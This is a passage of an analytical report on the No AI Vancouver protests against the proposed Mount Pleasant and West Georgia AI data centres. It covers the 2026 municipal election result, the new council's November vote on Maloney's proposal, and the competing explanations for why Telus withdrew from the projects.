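No AI Vancouver planned its third demonstration for Sunday 26 July at the Vancouver Art Gallery. It chose a rally instead of a march to give supporters more time to meet one another and hear about next steps as the group prepared for the election. The advertised speakers included union leaders from the Canadian Animation Guild and parents from PACES, a group that urges caution about AI in schools. Organisers expected hundreds of people, but the actual turnout is unclear.

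Organiser Guerric Haché told Daily Hive that the group wanted to show "a concrete electoral risk" to politicians who would not commit to a pause. By then, the group was asking for a pause on "hyperscale" data centres until there were rules to manage their effects, involve the public and benefit the community. This was much closer to Maloney's position than to founder Torin LaRocque's comment in May that Canada should have no data centres. Mount Pleasant may be too small to count as hyperscale, so the pause might not have covered it.

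Haché also called data centres "dead weight to a city", saying they bring fewer jobs and less foot traffic than offices on the same land. Haché claimed that federal investment meant the projects were already costing taxpayers money, but the federal government had not announced any funding terms.

#### Questions for candidates

LaRocque told Fishman in August that the group was asking every candidate where they stood on AI. This was a sensible use of the delay, since the winners would decide on the rezoning. It isn't clear how many candidates replied, or whether the group asked about the two buildings specifically. A candidate could be worried about AI in general and still vote for a data centre in an industrial zone.

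#### The march of 3 October

The group's next march was two weeks before the election, on a date it called the International Day of Protest Against AI. The schedule, which Ecosocialists Vancouver reposted, began with sign-making at 10 a.m. in Jonathan Rogers Park, a few blocks from the Mount Pleasant site. Municipal candidates were to speak at noon, and the march was to leave at 1 p.m. and reach the Art Gallery at 3 p.m. The route was roughly the reverse of the June march, which had ended at City Hall.

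There seems to be no published estimate of turnout for this march either. Without turnout figures for July or October, it is impossible to tell whether the movement kept growing after June. The petition grew in July, but signing an online petition takes much less effort than marching.

### The election of 17 October

Fry, the Green candidate, won the mayoralty, beating Sim, Kareem Allam, Colleen Hardwick and councillor Rebecca Bligh (Jäger, 2026, *Pete Fry elected mayor of Vancouver*). The new council is "dominated by the Greens and COPE", according to *The Greening of Vancouver City Hall* (Hyslop, St. Denis and colleagues, 2026).

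Only Orr, Maloney and Mike Klassen of the new council had been councillors before the election (Jäger, 2026, *Vancouverites elect almost entirely new slate of city councillors*). Klassen is therefore the only one left of the seven who voted against Maloney's study in July.

Yi-Kieran won a council seat. Allen did not become mayor, and Jäger does not list her among the candidates Fry beat. She may have left the mayoral race before election day or finished well behind. It is also unclear whether she won a council seat.

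The parties had given voters a real choice on data centres, though some of their positions were clearer than others.

| Party | Position or record before the vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COPE | Wanted a moratorium until governments had written rules | One of the two leading parties on council; Orr and Yi-Kieran elected |
| Greens | Fry voted against sending Mount Pleasant to a July hearing | Won the mayoralty; one of the two leading parties on council |
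| OneCity | Maloney wanted an independent assessment before the rezoning | Maloney re-elected |
| ABC | Voted down the assessment, then moved to postpone the hearing | Lost the mayoralty and its council majority; Klassen re-elected |

The Greens' position is the least clear. Emily Lowan called for a moratorium on behalf of the BC Green Party, which is separate from the city's Greens. Fry missed the July vote on Maloney's motion. His vote on 14 July suggests he had doubts about the project, or at least about the early hearing, but it did not commit him to refusing the rezoning.

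#### Did the data centres move votes?

The protests may have changed some votes, but there is no good evidence of how many. A survey asking Vancouver voters which issues decided their vote would help, but none seems to have been published.

ABC, which had voted down the study, lost badly, and the party that had campaigned hardest against the data centres did well. This fits the idea that the issue hurt ABC. Yi-Kieran had predicted in July that people would be thinking about data centres "when they go to the ballot box".

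An ordinary backlash against incumbents could also have produced this result. Surrey voters removed their mayor on the same night, as CP24's *Incumbents ousted in B.C.’s two biggest cities. RECAP* (2026) reported, and the Vancouver data centres were not a local issue there. Sim had other controversies, including his plan to put city reserves into Bitcoin. Klassen kept his seat despite voting against the study and promoting a technology hub, so politicians who opposed the protesters did not always lose.

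Vancouver voters choose up to ten councillors for the whole city, so a fairly small change in party support can replace most of the council. The nearly complete turnover therefore does not mean that nearly everyone changed their mind about ABC, let alone about data centres.

The election mattered for the rezoning even if data centres did not change how anyone voted, because it removed the majority that had rejected further study. Jäger (2026) reported in *Vancouver city council votes unanimously to 'address the risks'* that the new council unanimously backed Maloney's new version of the proposal on 18 November. Klassen must either have changed his position or missed the vote.

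That vote was one sign of a wider change. Five days earlier, Daily Hive's *Vancouver City Council's first 11 motions signal a strong change in direction* (2026) had described the new council's proposals as a break with the old council.

### Why did Telus leave?

Telus confirmed its withdrawal from both Vancouver projects in mid-November, four weeks after the election and a few days before council passed Maloney's motion. It did not give a reason.

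An unnamed source told Galea and Castaldo that a lack of local support had made Telus reconsider, and that the level of opposition would have made it challenging to proceed. This is the most direct evidence that the protests affected the projects, but it comes from one person, who may have had an interest in how the decision looked. A company might be more comfortable blaming local opposition than saying it no longer wanted to spend the money.

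Telus also had good business reasons to leave. Darren Entwistle, who announced the data centres in May, retired as chief executive at the end of June. His successor, Victor Dodig, has been selling assets and has cut the dividend. Telus's debt is mounting, and its shares had fallen nearly 25 per cent during the year, Nichols reported.

Dodig is still pursuing AI data centres. Galea and Castaldo report that the centres have become more central to the company's plans, but in a different form. Telus could connect other developers' data centres to its fibre network, and it is looking at data centre "shells", buildings with a secured power supply but no computers inside. Both would let it avoid some of the cost of buying chips that may soon be out of date. The Vancouver plan, with more than 60,000 chips, fit that strategy poorly regardless of what neighbours thought of it.

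Telus is still expanding in Kamloops and looking for other sites in British Columbia. Either explanation fits, since Telus could be looking elsewhere because of trouble with Vancouver residents or because it wants cheaper projects. The source also said that Telus remained open to opportunities at the two Vancouver sites, which would be strange if it thought local opposition made them hopeless.

The July delay may have contributed to Telus's decision to leave. If the old council had approved the rezoning that month, Telus would have had approval in principle before its new chief executive had settled on a strategy. Instead, by November it was waiting for a new council that was about to consider stricter rules and possible fees. The protests probably made leaving easier to justify, though Telus might have left anyway.

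### Where did the projects stand in early December?

Westbank says both data centres are going ahead. A spokesperson told Nichols that the company had already chosen its new partners and would announce them in the coming months. The spokesperson said the partners are Canadian and "will meet sovereignty requirements". If so, the projects may still qualify as sovereign AI, but that is hard to check until Westbank names the partners.

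| | Mount Pleasant | West Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Council has not decided | Already allows a data centre |
| Public hearing | No announced date | Not needed for the existing zoning |
| Permits | Still needed after the rezoning | Unclear |
| Building work | No reported work on the conversion | Work on the new steam plant premises and foundations under way in early 2026 |
| Operator | Unnamed | Unnamed |
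| Telus's opening date | End of 2026, now out of reach | Early 2029, not reconfirmed |

*Council attempts to tackle the many unknowns* (Dellplain, 27 November 2026) reported that Mount Pleasant still faced another round of public consultation. By early December the application had therefore been waiting more than four months since its cancelled hearing, and a hearing before the end of the year looks very unlikely. The wait could be much longer if staff decide that the new assessment applies to Westbank's existing application.

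The city had not yet changed its rules by late November, according to MobileSyrup's *Vancouver considering stricter rules, oversight for AI data centres* (2026).

West Georgia could move faster, but financing problems may delay it. Daily Hive's *Telus no longer a partner* lists related stories about a court appointing a receiver for another Westbank site downtown and about Allied Properties, a key partner in the West Georgia project. Allied has $4 billion of debt and is uncertain about its loans to Westbank. A ten-storey building full of expensive computers needs a great deal of financing, and Westbank has lost the partner that was going to buy the chips, though neither story shows that the data centre is in trouble.

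Telus's timetable for Kamloops has also slipped. Kamloops was not part of the Vancouver rezoning dispute, so this delay shows that AI data centres can fall behind schedule without a council postponing a hearing.
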